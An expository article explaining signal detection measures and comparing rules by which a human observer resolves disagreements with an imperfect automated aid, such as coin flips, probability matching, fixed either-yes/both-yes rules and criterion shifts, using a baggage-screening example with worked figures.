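# How people resolve disagreements with an unreliable automated aid: coin flips, probability matching and criterion shifts

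## The aided detection task and how performance is measured

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of a suitcase and has to decide whether it contains a knife. The screener sees no knife, but a computer program has analysed the same bag and displays text saying that one is present. The program judges 93% of bags correctly, but it could be wrong about this one. The screener makes the final decision. Participants in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) judged a series of such images, with and without an aid of this reliability.

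Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, treat this as an aided signal detection task. Each case is either signal (there is a knife) or noise (there is none). The aid is an automated system that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each case, and its reliability is the proportion of its verdicts that are correct. The observer is the person who sees the evidence, receives the aid's verdict and decides. A soldier who uses a combat identification system to tell friend from foe faces the same kind of task. In all these tasks, the difficulty is deciding what to do when the aid's verdict conflicts with the observer's own judgment.

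### Evidence, criterion and sensitivity

In signal detection theory, a judge, human or automatic, compares the evidence for a signal in each case with a criterion and answers "signal" if the evidence exceeds it. For the screener, the evidence might be how knife-like the most suspicious shape in the bag looks. Signal cases yield more evidence on average than noise cases, but the amount varies and the two distributions overlap. For example, an umbrella handle can look more like a knife than a real knife seen edge-on. The hit rate is the proportion of signal cases that the judge calls "signal", and the false alarm rate is the proportion of noise cases that the judge calls "signal".

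*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the evidence on noise cases follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence on signal cases follows one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A judge who answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5 has a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 30.9%. Raising this criterion to 1, midway between the two means, makes the judge less willing to say yes but doesn't change the quality of the evidence. The hit rate falls to 84.1% and the false alarm rate to 15.9%.

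Two statistics keep these things apart. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well the judge tells signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The criterion, c, measures which way the judge leans:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

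In the example, the cut-off at 0.5 gives d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c = −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. The cut-off at 1 gives the same d′ but c = 0. A judge with a negative c leans towards yes, one with a positive c leans towards no, and one with c = 0 is unbiased.

The formula for c is not printed the same way in every paper. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared aided observers with several statistical models, and much of the later work builds on it. In its accepted manuscript, the general definition of c has a minus sign between the two z terms where there should be a plus. The misprinted formula always gives −d′/2, which reflects only sensitivity, not bias. This is clearly a slip, because the same manuscript has the plus sign in its formula for one of the models. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors also leave out the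 minus sign in front of the bracket, so a negative c in those papers means a leaning towards no.

Percentage correct is a simpler measure, but it mixes sensitivity with bias. When half the cases contain signals, the judge with the cut-off at 0.5 is right 81.2% of the time and the judge with the cut-off at 1 is right 84.1% of the time, though both are equally sensitive. Two such judges will also disagree on some cases simply because their criteria differ. In the 1940s, radiologists noticed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and differences in criterion turned out to be part of the explanation.

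An aid's reliability also doesn't show which kind of error the aid tends to make. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots alerts about aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in 80 events; in another it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Both alerts were 75% reliable, but the criterion, c, was about −0.1 for the balanced alert and −0.6 for the one prone to false alarms, so a pilot would have good reason to treat their warnings differently.

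d′ is independent of the criterion only if both evidence distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Experimenters cannot test these assumptions with yes-or-no data, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly doubtful. A participant with no false alarms has an infinite d′, so experimenters adjust the counts slightly before calculating it. Bartlett and McCarley added 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

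To measure aided performance, the experimenter applies the same formulas to the observer's final decisions. This treats the observer and the aid as a single judge with a hit rate, a false alarm rate and a d′. The experimenter can then compare the aided d′ with the d′ of the observer alone and of the aid alone.

### Two judges who disagree on a fifth of cases

The running example has two judges, an observer with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. Both are unbiased, and half the cases are signals. Their errors are independent within each class of case, so among signals, and likewise among non-signals, knowing that one judge is wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. An unbiased judge's accuracy is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below the point d′/2 standard deviations above the mean, which is 84.1% for the observer and 93.3% for the aid.

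The numbers in this example are close to those of a real experiment. Bartlett and McCarley showed people images made of blue and orange dots, in a 52 to 48 ratio, and asked which colour was more common. With orange counted as the signal, unaided participants had hit rates of about 82% and false alarm rates of about 14%, which corresponds to a d′ near 2. To simulate the aid, a computer drew a number on each trial from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 for a mostly orange image and on −1.5 for a mostly blue one. The aid's verdict was orange if the number was above zero, which gives a d′ of 3. The draw did not depend on how the particular image looked, so the aid's errors were independent of the participants' errors, as in the example.

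Multiplying the two judges' accuracies and error rates gives the expected outcome of 1,000 cases:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observer right** | 785 | 56 | 841 |
| **Observer wrong** | 148 | 11 | 159 |
| **Total** | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The answer is yes or no, so the person and the aid disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens on 148 + 56 = 204 cases, or about 20%. The aid is right on 148 of these, or about 72%.

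That figure is well below 93%, and an observer could easily confuse the two. An experiment's instructions or a product's specification give the aid's reliability over all cases, in most of which the observer would have reached the same answer anyway. When the observer and the aid disagree, someone who is right 84% of the time has given the opposite answer, which is evidence against the aid. The aid's overall odds of being right are about 14 to 1 and the observer's are 5.3 to 1, so the odds in favour of the aid when they disagree are the ratio of the two, about 2.6 to 1. The aid would be right in 93% of disagreements only if the observer were guessing, and in half of them if the observer were as accurate as the aid.

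Two of the assumptions matter a good deal for the screener. One is that signals make up half the cases. Suppose instead that one bag in ten holds a knife and that both judges keep the same hit and false alarm rates. The aid is still right on 72% of all disagreements, but its accuracy now depends heavily on which judge reports the knife. The aid is right only 23% of the time when it reports a knife and the screener sees none, but 96% of the time when the screener sees a knife and it reports none. So in the case at the beginning, the screener should lean towards the program if half the bags hold knives and against it if a tenth do, at least when the two verdicts are the only evidence.

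The other assumption is that the aid and the observer err independently. In practice, a program and a screener examine the same bag, and both may miss a knife at an awkward angle. If shared difficulties raised the number of cases on which both are wrong from 11 to 30 in 1,000, while each judge's accuracy stayed the same, disagreements would fall to about 165 and the aid would be right on 78% of them. The observer would have fewer warnings of a possible error, and there would be more errors that the observer could not correct by choosing between the two verdicts.

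### Why policies differ only on disagreements

If both judgements are yes, any sensible observer answers yes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formalises this as a condition called Agreement, which requires a rule for combining a human's judgement with a machine's to return their shared judgement whenever they coincide. The condition guarantees little by itself, since two judges who are barely better than chance will both be right on only slightly more than a quarter of cases. In the running example, following it gives the right answer on the 785 cases where both are right and the wrong answer on the 11 where both are wrong. Breaking it there would be a mistake, because the shared judgement is correct 98.7% of the time.

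The condition also covers policies such as lowering the criterion after the aid reports a signal. Evidence above the old criterion is also above the new one, so every yes stays a yes. The answer can change only when the observer alone would have said no, and so would have disagreed with the aid.

What separates one policy from another is therefore how it settles the 204 disagreements. *Beyond AI advice*, a paper from 2026, breaks aided accuracy down in this way, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also assumes independent errors. With the numbers of the running example, its equation becomes:

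aided accuracy = 0.785 + 0.148 × a + 0.056 × (1 − b)

Here a is the proportion of disagreements on which the observer adopts the aid's verdict when the aid is right, and b is the same proportion when the aid is wrong. An observer who resolved every disagreement incorrectly would be correct on 78.5% of cases. One who resolved every disagreement correctly, which requires some way of knowing when the aid has erred, would be correct on 98.9%. To do better than the aid alone, the observer must resolve more than 148 of the 204 disagreements correctly, which requires a high a and a low b. Only the observer's own evidence could produce a difference between a and b, because the aid's bare verdict looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

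Measuring a and b is difficult when participants answer only once per trial. Bartlett and McCarley showed participants the aid's verdict for one second, then the image, and participants gave a single answer. When that answer matched the aid's verdict, the participant may have deferred to the aid or may have reached the same answer unaided, and there is no record of what they would have said alone on that trial. In such experiments, researchers infer the deference rate, the proportion of disagreements on which the observer adopts the aid's verdict, from performance on separate unaided trials.

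### From combined detectors to misuse and disuse

Wickens and Colcombe trace the study of joint human and automated detection to Pollack and Madans's 1964 work on combinations of detectors. They considered fixed rules, such as answering yes only if both detectors do. According to Bartlett and McCarley, Pollack and Madans found that people with an aid had lower sensitivity than these rules predicted, so researchers have known about the shortfall in aided performance since about the start of the field.

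Sorkin and Woods (1985) gave the detailed analysis in *Systems with Human Monitors*. They considered flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where a person acts as an "alerted monitor". An automatic subsystem raises an alarm, and the person may then examine the data and confirm or reject it. This role is narrower than the screener's, who inspects every bag whether or not the aid has reported anything. Sorkin and Woods modelled the person and the subsystem as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's criterion to give the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the whole system, which depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin published the model in which the observer's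 criterion moves with the aid's verdict.

The usual terms for poor use of an aid came later, when Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. In a detection task, misuse means acting on the aid's verdicts uncritically, and disuse means giving them less weight than the aid's reliability warrants. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse and observed that designers often choose an alarm's criterion without considering how rare the event is. If one bag in ten held a knife, nearly four in ten of the alarms in the running example would be false, even though the aid is right 93% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe report that in some systems for detecting conflicts between aircraft, well over half the alarms may be false.

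The deference rate alone does not reveal either fault. An observer in the running example who overruled the aid at every disagreement would make 92 fewer correct decisions in 1,000 than one who always gave way, which is plainly disuse. But two observers who both give way on 70% of disagreements can differ widely in accuracy, depending on whether they hold out on the cases the aid got wrong. Researchers therefore judge an observer by efficiency, which is how close aided performance comes to the best that the same observer and aid could achieve.

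## Rules that use only the two verdicts: coin flips, probability matching and fixed rules

The simplest rules for resolving disagreements use only the two verdicts. If a screener sees no knife in a bag but the program reports one, the screener could apply such a rule without looking at the image again. It would make no difference whether the bag looked plainly harmless or the screener had almost reported a knife. Bartlett and McCarley used several of these rules as benchmarks, partly because a designer who knows the hit and false alarm rates of an observer and an aid can calculate in advance how well each rule would perform.

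### Deferring at random

Suppose the observer adopts the aid's verdict on a random proportion p of disagreements and keeps the original answer on the rest. Because chance decides, the observer gives way as often when the aid is wrong as when it is right. In the earlier equation for aided accuracy, a and b both become p:

aided accuracy = 0.785 + 0.148p + 0.056(1 − p) = 0.841 + 0.092p

Here 0.841 is the observer's own accuracy and 0.092 is the aid's lead over it. With h for the observer's accuracy and r for the aid's reliability, the general formula is:

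aided accuracy = h + p(r − h)

The same result follows more quickly from the fact that when the observer and the aid agree, it doesn't matter whose verdict the observer gives. Someone who defers to the aid on a random 30% of disagreements therefore performs just like someone who copies it on a random 30% of all cases, so their accuracy lies 30% of the way from h to r.

The formula also doesn't depend on independent errors. In the earlier variant with shared difficulties, the aid is right on 129 of the roughly 165 disagreements and the observer on 37. The aid's lead is still 92 cases, so an observer who defers at random gains exactly as much as before.

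The hit and false alarm rates of the team mix in the same proportions:

team hit rate = (1 − p) × observer's hit rate + p × aid's hit rate

team false alarm rate = (1 − p) × observer's false alarm rate + p × aid's false alarm rate

Both formulas assume, as Bartlett and McCarley did, that the observer's own criterion is the same with the aid as without it.

Random deference is never more accurate than the better judge working alone, because its accuracy is an average of the two judges' accuracies and an average cannot exceed the larger number. The same holds for d′. On a graph of hit rate against false alarm rate, a judge's point moves along an arch from the bottom left corner to the top right as the criterion goes from strict to lenient, and a higher d′ means a higher arch. The team's point lies on the straight line between the observer's point and the aid's. Both of those points are on or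 under the more sensitive judge's arch, so the line between them is too.

A random mixture can have a lower d′ than either judge. For example, two judges might each have a d′ of 2, one with a criterion of −0.5 and the other with a criterion of +0.5. Their hit rates are 93.3% and 69.1%, and their false alarm rates are 30.9% and 6.7%. Choosing between them at random gives a hit rate of 81.2%, a false alarm rate of 18.8% and a d′ of 1.77. The team behaves like a single judge whose criterion varies from case to case, and that variation makes it worse at telling signal from noise.

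### Coin flips and best decides

The coin flip is random deference with p = 0.5. Its accuracy is the average of the observer's and the aid's, which is 88.7% in the running example. The observer settles 102 of the 204 disagreements correctly. The coin flip improves on the observer's 84.1% accuracy alone, but only because the aid is more accurate than the observer. If the aid were less accurate, flipping a coin would lower the observer's accuracy.

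The rule comes from research on pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had two participants watch the same two brief displays, each containing six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each participant privately chose the display they thought contained it. If their choices differed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then both learned the correct answer.

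Bahrami and colleagues compared the pairs with four models, which differ in what one person can convey to another. In the coin flip model, the partners convey only their choices and have no basis for preferring either. The researchers expected this result because of earlier work on groups that receive no feedback. In the "behaviour and feedback" model, the partners also convey only their choices, but they learn from feedback which of them is more accurate and come to rely on that person. Bartlett and McCarley adapted this model to automated aids under the name "best decides".

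Bahrami and colleagues measured sensitivity by the slope of a curve that relates a person's choices to the difference in contrast. A steeper slope means that the person's choices follow small differences more closely. If the partners' slopes are s₁ and s₂, the predictions are:

coin flip: (s₁ + s₂)/2

best decides: the larger of s₁ and s₂

The coin flip formula would give 2.5 in the running example if it were applied directly to d′. Bartlett and McCarley instead average the hit rates and the false alarm rates and then compute d′, which gives 2.42. The results differ because z is not linear, so the z of an average is not the average of the z's. The right value to compare with an observer's aided d′ is 2.42, because aided d′ also comes from hit and false alarm rates.

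Pairs who could talk did better than either rule allows. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of similarly able partners, joint decisions were more sensitive than those of the better member. The same was true in a further experiment where nobody learned the correct answers. The researchers concluded that partners told each other how confident they felt on each trial.

The result was different for 14 other pairs, who could exchange only their choices. On each disagreement, the computer picked one partner at random to make the final decision, and both then learned the right answer. These pairs were no more sensitive than their better member, as the "best decides" rule predicts. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of an observer with a yes-or-no aid, since the person who decided had seen the displays and knew only the other's verdict. However, it is weak evidence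 that anyone followed the rule. The person who decided also knew how clear their own view had been, and a partly successful attempt to use that knowledge could have produced the same sensitivity.

When the experimenters secretly degraded one partner's display, sharing confidence no longer gave pairs an advantage over their better member. Most pairs in which the weaker member had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse together than the stronger member would have done alone, so "best decides" would have been a better policy for them. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) explains this with the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. An umpire who sounds sure may have seen a large overstep badly or a small one well, and the other umpire cannot tell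 which.

A rule that always follows the more confident partner has a similar weakness. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied it to the recorded choices of 29 pairs. The rule's decisions were better than those of the pair's better member when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity, and worse below that. People can't use this rule with an aid that reports only yes or no, because it gives no confidence rating to compare with their own. Results from pairs of people also may not predict aided performance well. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people who worked with an aid were considerably less efficient than people who worked with each other.

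Under the best-decides rule, an aided observer sets p = 1 if the aid is more sensitive and p = 0 if the aid is less sensitive. The team's d′ is then the larger of the two. In the running example, the observer always copies the aid and is right in 93.3% of cases. No value of p does better, but the observer's inspection of the bag contributes nothing.

The rule takes little effort, but the observer must know which judge is more sensitive. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments were well placed to judge this, because the instructions gave the aid's reliability as 93% and they saw after every trial whether their answer was correct. An airport screener has much less to go on, because screeners rarely learn about a knife that both they and the program missed.

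The more sensitive judge can be the less accurate one. An aid with a d′ of 3 and a strong bias towards yes (c = −1.2) would be right on only 80.7% of cases when half of them are signals, whereas the observer in the running example is right on 84.1%. Under best decides, as Bartlett and McCarley define it, the pair would still go with the aid because it is more sensitive. In the running example both judges are unbiased, so the more sensitive one is also the more accurate.

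### Probability matching

An observer who knows that the aid is right 93% of the time might feel that it deserves to win 93% of the arguments. Probability matching, as Bartlett and McCarley define it, is random deference with p equal to the aid's reliability:

aided accuracy = h + r(r − h)

In the running example, this gives an accuracy of 0.841 + 0.933 × 0.092, or 92.7%, with a d′ of 2.91. The observer makes about six more errors in 1,000 cases than someone who always follows the aid. The difference is small because the aid is so reliable that both policies lead to the same action on nearly every disagreement.

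Subtracting the coin flip's accuracy from that of probability matching leaves:

(r − 0.5)(r − h)

The first bracket is positive for any aid that does better than guessing, so matching beats a coin flip only if the second is also positive, meaning that the aid is more accurate than the observer. In the running example, the difference is 0.433 × 0.092, or 4 percentage points in favour of matching. If the same observer had an aid that was 75% reliable, a coin flip would give an accuracy of 79.6% and matching would give 77.3%, because with matching the observer would defer more often to the less accurate aid. The observer would do best to ignore this aid and stay at 84.1%.

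The idea of probability matching comes from experiments on prediction. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* describes a typical task, in which a participant predicts which of two coloured lights will come on next. The green light comes on in 70% of trials and the blue light in 30%. Someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time. The paper reports that people in such tasks have tended to predict green only about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* notes that this behaviour is odd, because the person sometimes picks the answer that the available evidence makes less likely, but adds that many studies support matching as a description of how people choose in such tasks.

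People responded to alarms in a similar way. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task that required continuous attention and interrupted them with alarms like those in an airliner's cockpit. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms that were likely to be true. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

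These figures show how often the students responded, but not how they chose which alarms to answer. A busy student might skip an alarm because it came at a bad moment. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same main result, found that the difficulty of the main task and the importance of the alarm both modestly affected response rates. So the students were not simply responding at random at a rate fixed by the alarms' track record.

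More importantly, these students had no raw evidence to examine. Bartlett and McCarley note this about the experiment by Bliss and colleagues and about a 2002 study by Wiegmann, which they cite as another case of matching with an automated aid. A student who hears an alarm and cannot check it has no verdict of their own, so there can be no disagreement with the alarm. Bartlett and McCarley extended matching to observers who do have a verdict, so they had to decide which probability the observer would match.

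In the running example, people could match either the aid's overall reliability of 93% or its 72% accuracy on disagreements. Bliss and colleagues reported that people matched the chance that an alarm was true, given that it had sounded. For a screener, the closest equivalent is the chance that the program is right, given that the screener has reached the opposite verdict, which is 72%. Bartlett and McCarley's formula uses the 93%. This is reasonable for their experiments because the instructions stated that figure, and participants would have had to work out the other themselves.

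An observer who matches the aid's overall reliability defers to it on 93% of disagreements and settles about 142 of the 204 correctly. An observer who works out and matches the correct probability defers on 72% and settles only about 123 correctly, so overall accuracy is 90.8% rather than 92.7%. When the aid is more accurate than the observer, every increase in p improves performance, so here an observer who confuses the two figures does better.

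Matching the 72% has the advantage that it is never worse than a coin flip when the observer's and the aid's errors are independent and half the cases are signals. The aid is then right on more than half of disagreements exactly when it is more accurate than the observer, so this kind of matcher always favors the more accurate judge. With the 75% aid, the observer would give way on only 36% of disagreements and be right on 80.8% of all cases, against 79.6% for the coin flip.

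Neither kind of matching is as good as always choosing the likelier answer. If the aid is right on 72% of disagreements and the observer has nothing else to go on, the aid's verdict is the better bet on each one. An observer who always defers settles 148 of the 204 disagreements correctly. Even an observer who knows that the aid will be wrong on the other 56 can't tell which ones they are, and overruling the aid on a random selection loses more correct answers than it gains.

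A person could also match a probability that changes from case to case. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* is about this version, in which the person chooses each answer in proportion to how likely it seems from the evidence on that trial. Such a person would keep their own answer when the aid disagrees more often after a clear view than after a poor one. This policy uses the strength of the person's evidence, which the rules in this section do not use.

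### Yes if either says yes, and yes only if both do

The remaining rules involve no chance. The observer answers yes if at least one of the two verdicts is yes under the either-yes rule, and only if both are yes under the both-yes rule. Bartlett and McCarley credit these rules to Pollack and Madans. They call the first the "no/no" model, because a no answer requires two no verdicts, and the second the "yes/yes" model, because a yes answer requires two yes verdicts.

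If the judges' errors are independent within signals and within noise, the either-yes team misses a signal only when both judges miss it, and avoids a false alarm only when both judges avoid one:

team hit rate = 1 − (1 − observer's hit rate)(1 − aid's hit rate)

team false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − observer's false alarm rate)(1 − aid's false alarm rate)

For the both-yes rule, one simply multiplies the two hit rates and the two false alarm rates. On the running example, with half the cases signals, the rules give these results:

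| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer alone | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 2.42 | 0 |
| Matching the 72% | 90.8% | 9.2% | 90.8% | 2.66 | 0 |
| Probability matching (93%) | 92.7% | 7.3% | 92.7% | 2.91 | 0 |
| Best decides | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 3.00 | 0 |
| Either-yes | 98.9% | 21.5% | 88.7% | 3.09 | −0.76 |
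| Both-yes | 78.5% | 1.1% | 88.7% | 3.09 | +0.76 |

The last two rows look contradictory because the fixed rules have the highest d′ in the table, above even the aid's, but the same percentage of correct answers as the coin flip.

The tie is exact. An observer who follows the either-yes rule defers when only the aid reports a knife and overrules the aid when only the observer has seen one. The running example has 102 disagreements of each kind, and the aid is right on about 74 of the 102 in both. The observer therefore settles about 74 correctly by deferring and about 28 by overruling, for a total of 102 out of 204, the same as with a coin. The both-yes rule defers where the either-yes rule overrules, and vice versa, so its total is the same.

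The two rules produce different kinds of errors. In 500 signal and 500 noise cases, the coin flip produces about 56 misses and 56 false alarms, and the either-yes rule produces about 5 misses and 107 false alarms. Both make about 113 errors in total, so they have the same percentage correct. Their d′ values differ because d′ also depends on how the errors are split between misses and false alarms, since the function z stretches proportions close to 0% or 100%.

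The aid alone misses 33 of the 500 signals and gives 33 false alarms. The either-yes rule prevents 28 of these misses, which raises the hit rate from 93.3% to 98.9% and its z from 1.50 to 2.30. It also adds 74 false alarms, which raises the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 21.5% and its z from −1.50 to −0.79. Since d′ is the z of the hit rate minus the z of the false alarm rate, it rises by 0.09 (0.80 − 0.71), even though the rule makes 46 more errors than the aid alone.

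This is not a defect of d′, because the either-yes team should be compared with an aid that leans equally far towards yes. If the designer lowered the aid's criterion until its false alarm rate reached 21.5%, its hit rate would be 98.6%, compared with the team's 98.9%. The team is more sensitive, but the difference is fewer than two misses per 500 signals.

A single unbiased judge with a d′ of 3.09 would be right on 93.9% of cases. The observer cannot reach that figure by combining the two verdicts, because each verdict comes from a criterion that is already fixed. The two verdicts can combine in only four ways, and the best rule gives the likelier answer for each combination. When half the cases are signals, this means following the aid at every disagreement, so no rule that uses only the two verdicts can exceed 93.3% in the running example.

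The extra sensitivity also depends on independent errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat a person and an advisory program as one composite system whose dependability often depends on the diversity between its parts. Under the either-yes rule, a second judge who misses the same knives as the first adds little protection. In the variant with shared difficulties, if the shared errors are split evenly between signals and noise, the team's hit rate drops to 97.0% and its false alarm rate to 19.5%, giving a d′ of 2.74, well below that of the aid alone. Accuracy stays at 88.7% because the extra misses and the avoided false alarms cancel out.

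The fixed rules are poor policies for getting correct answers when half the cases are signals and both kinds of error matter equally, as in Bartlett and McCarley's task. In one of their experiments, participants gained 5 points for each correct answer and lost 5 for each error. The rules can be much better under other conditions. If only one bag in ten holds a knife, "no" is the more likely answer whenever the observer and the aid disagree, and an observer who always answers "no" to disagreements is following the both-yes rule. That rule is then 96.9% accurate, while the aid alone is still 93.3% accurate and the either-yes rule is only 80.6% accurate. Someone who answered "no" to every bag without looking would be right 90% of the time, more often than someone using the coin flip.

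If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the both-yes rule gives the most correct answers in the running example when fewer than about 28% of cases are signals, and the either-yes rule does so when more than about 72% are. Between those figures, following the aid is best. A fixed rule can therefore beat the better judge, which random deference never can, because the rule lets the observer defer to the aid's yes but not its no, or the reverse.

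Few airports would choose a rule by counting correct answers, though. In 1,000 bags of which 100 hold knives, the both-yes rule misses 21 knives and produces about 10 false alarms. Following the aid misses 7 and produces 60, and the either-yes rule misses 1 and produces 193. The best rule depends on how many needless searches an airport would accept to catch one more knife. The both-yes rule is best if a missed knife is no worse than about three false alarms. Following the aid is best if a missed knife is as bad as about three to 24 false alarms, and the either-yes rule is best if it is worse than that.

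## Shifting one's criterion after the aid speaks

When the program reports a knife that the screener has not seen, the screener has more reason to defer to it after hesitating over a dark shape than after clearly seeing a harmless bag. Coin flips, probability matching and the fixed rules don't take this difference into account.

In Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent criterion model, the observer does use the strength of the evidence. The aid gives its verdict first. The observer sets a lower criterion if the verdict was yes and a higher one if it was no, then examines the image and answers yes if the evidence exceeds that criterion. By 2017, according to Bartlett and McCarley, this was the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids.

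### From the verdict to the criterion

The best criteria follow from the odds of a signal. In the running example, half the bags hold knives, so the odds of a knife are 1 to 1 before the aid responds. The aid responds yes to 93.3% of bags with a knife and 6.7% of bags without one, so a yes is about 14 times as likely for a bag with a knife. The odds of a knife are about 14 to 1 after a yes and about 1 to 14 after a no.

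The observer's own evidence then changes these odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times likelier it is in a signal case than in a noise case, and multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the final odds. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the observer should answer yes whenever the final odds favour a signal. That happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [1 − p(signal | verdict)] / p(signal | verdict)

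where p(signal | verdict) is the probability of a signal given what the aid reported. After a yes this probability is 0.933, so β is 0.067/0.933, or about 1/14. The observer should agree with the aid unless the evidence is more than 14 times likelier in a bag without a knife. After a no, β is 14.

It remains to turn β into a point on the scale of evidence. If the observer measures evidence in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two distributions, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is d′ times its distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

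c* = ln β / d′

The natural logarithm of 1/14 is −2.64. Dividing this by the observer's d′ of 2 gives a best criterion of −1.32 after a yes, and the best criterion after a no is +1.32.

For example, suppose the aid reports a knife in each of two bags. In the first, the observer's evidence lies at −0.5, a value 2.7 times more likely without a knife than with one. The odds of a knife fall from 14 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so the observer should still answer yes. In the second, the evidence lies at −2, which is about 55 times more likely without a knife. The odds are now nearly 4 to 1 against a knife, so the observer should overrule the aid. An observer working alone with a criterion of 0 would have answered no to both bags.

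### Rare signals, unequal costs and biased aids

When signals are rare, the same formula raises both criteria. If one bag in ten holds a knife, an unaided observer's best criterion is +1.10. A yes from the aid lowers it by 1.32, to −0.22, and a no raises it by 1.32, to +2.42. An alarm from this aid therefore roughly offsets the rarity of knives, and the screener should judge the image almost as if half the bags held one.

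The both-yes rule did so well with rare signals because its criteria are close to the best pair, which is −0.22 after the aid says yes and +2.42 after it says no. An observer who follows the rule keeps a criterion of 0 after a yes and a criterion too high for any evidence to reach after a no. The best pair gives 97.0% correct answers and the both-yes rule 96.9%.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, multiply β by a further term for how bad each type of error is. In their example, the observer and the aid both have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The best criterion without an aid is −0.69. The aid leans towards yes, with a criterion of −0.3, so an alarm is weaker evidence than no alarm. The observer should therefore lower the criterion by only 0.63 after an alarm, to −1.32, but raise it by 1.01 when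 there is none, to +0.31.

They add that the best difference between the two settings depends only on the aid, not on the observer's sensitivity. This is true of ln β but not of c, which is ln β divided by the observer's d′. With the aid in the running example, an observer whose d′ is 1 should move c by 2.64 in each direction, and one whose d′ is 3 should move it by only 0.88. The less sensitive observer therefore needs more extreme evidence to overrule the same aid.

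### Performance with the best criteria

An observer with two criteria has two hit rates, one for each verdict from the aid. The team's hit rate is their average, weighted by how often the aid gives each verdict on signal cases, and the false alarm rate works the same way on noise cases. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to the experimental paper *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formulas:

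team hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c₊) × aid's hit rate + Φ(d′/2 − c₋) × (1 − aid's hit rate)

team false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) × aid's false alarm rate + Φ(−d′/2 − c₋) × (1 − aid's false alarm rate)

Here d′ is the observer's own sensitivity, c₊ and c₋ are the observer's criteria after the aid's yes and after its no, and Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard normal curve into the proportion of the distribution below it.

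In the running example, the observer detects 99.0% of the knives that the aid also reports and 37.5% of those it misses. The team's hit rate is 0.990 × 0.933 + 0.375 × 0.067, or 94.9%, and its false alarm rate is 0.625 × 0.067 + 0.010 × 0.933, or 5.1%. The observer is therefore right in 94.9% of cases, with a d′ of about 3.27. An observer who always followed the aid would be right in 93.3% of cases, with a d′ of 3.

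The accepted manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper has a second misprint, in the false alarm formula. The last weight is given as one minus the observer's false alarm rate after the aid says "no", but it should be one minus the aid's false alarm rate. The error is easy to miss because, in the running example, the wrong formula gives 5.2% instead of 5.1%.

### Why random deference cannot match this

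The gain comes entirely from the 204 disagreements in 1,000 cases. With the best criteria, the observer gives way on about 170 of them and overrules the aid on the other 35, where the observer's own evidence is strong:

| Observer's evidence against the aid's verdict | Disagreements | Aid right | Observer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (within 1.32 of the midpoint) | 170 | 139 | 31 |
| Strong (beyond 1.32) | 35 | 10 | 25 |

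(The rows add up to slightly more than 204 because of rounding.) The observer corrects 25 of the aid's errors but makes about 10 new ones, a net gain of roughly 15 correct answers in 1,000 over always following the aid. In the earlier equation for aided accuracy, a is 94% and b is 55%. The observer still accepts more than half of the aid's errors on disagreements, because in those cases the evidence against the aid was too weak to justify overruling it.

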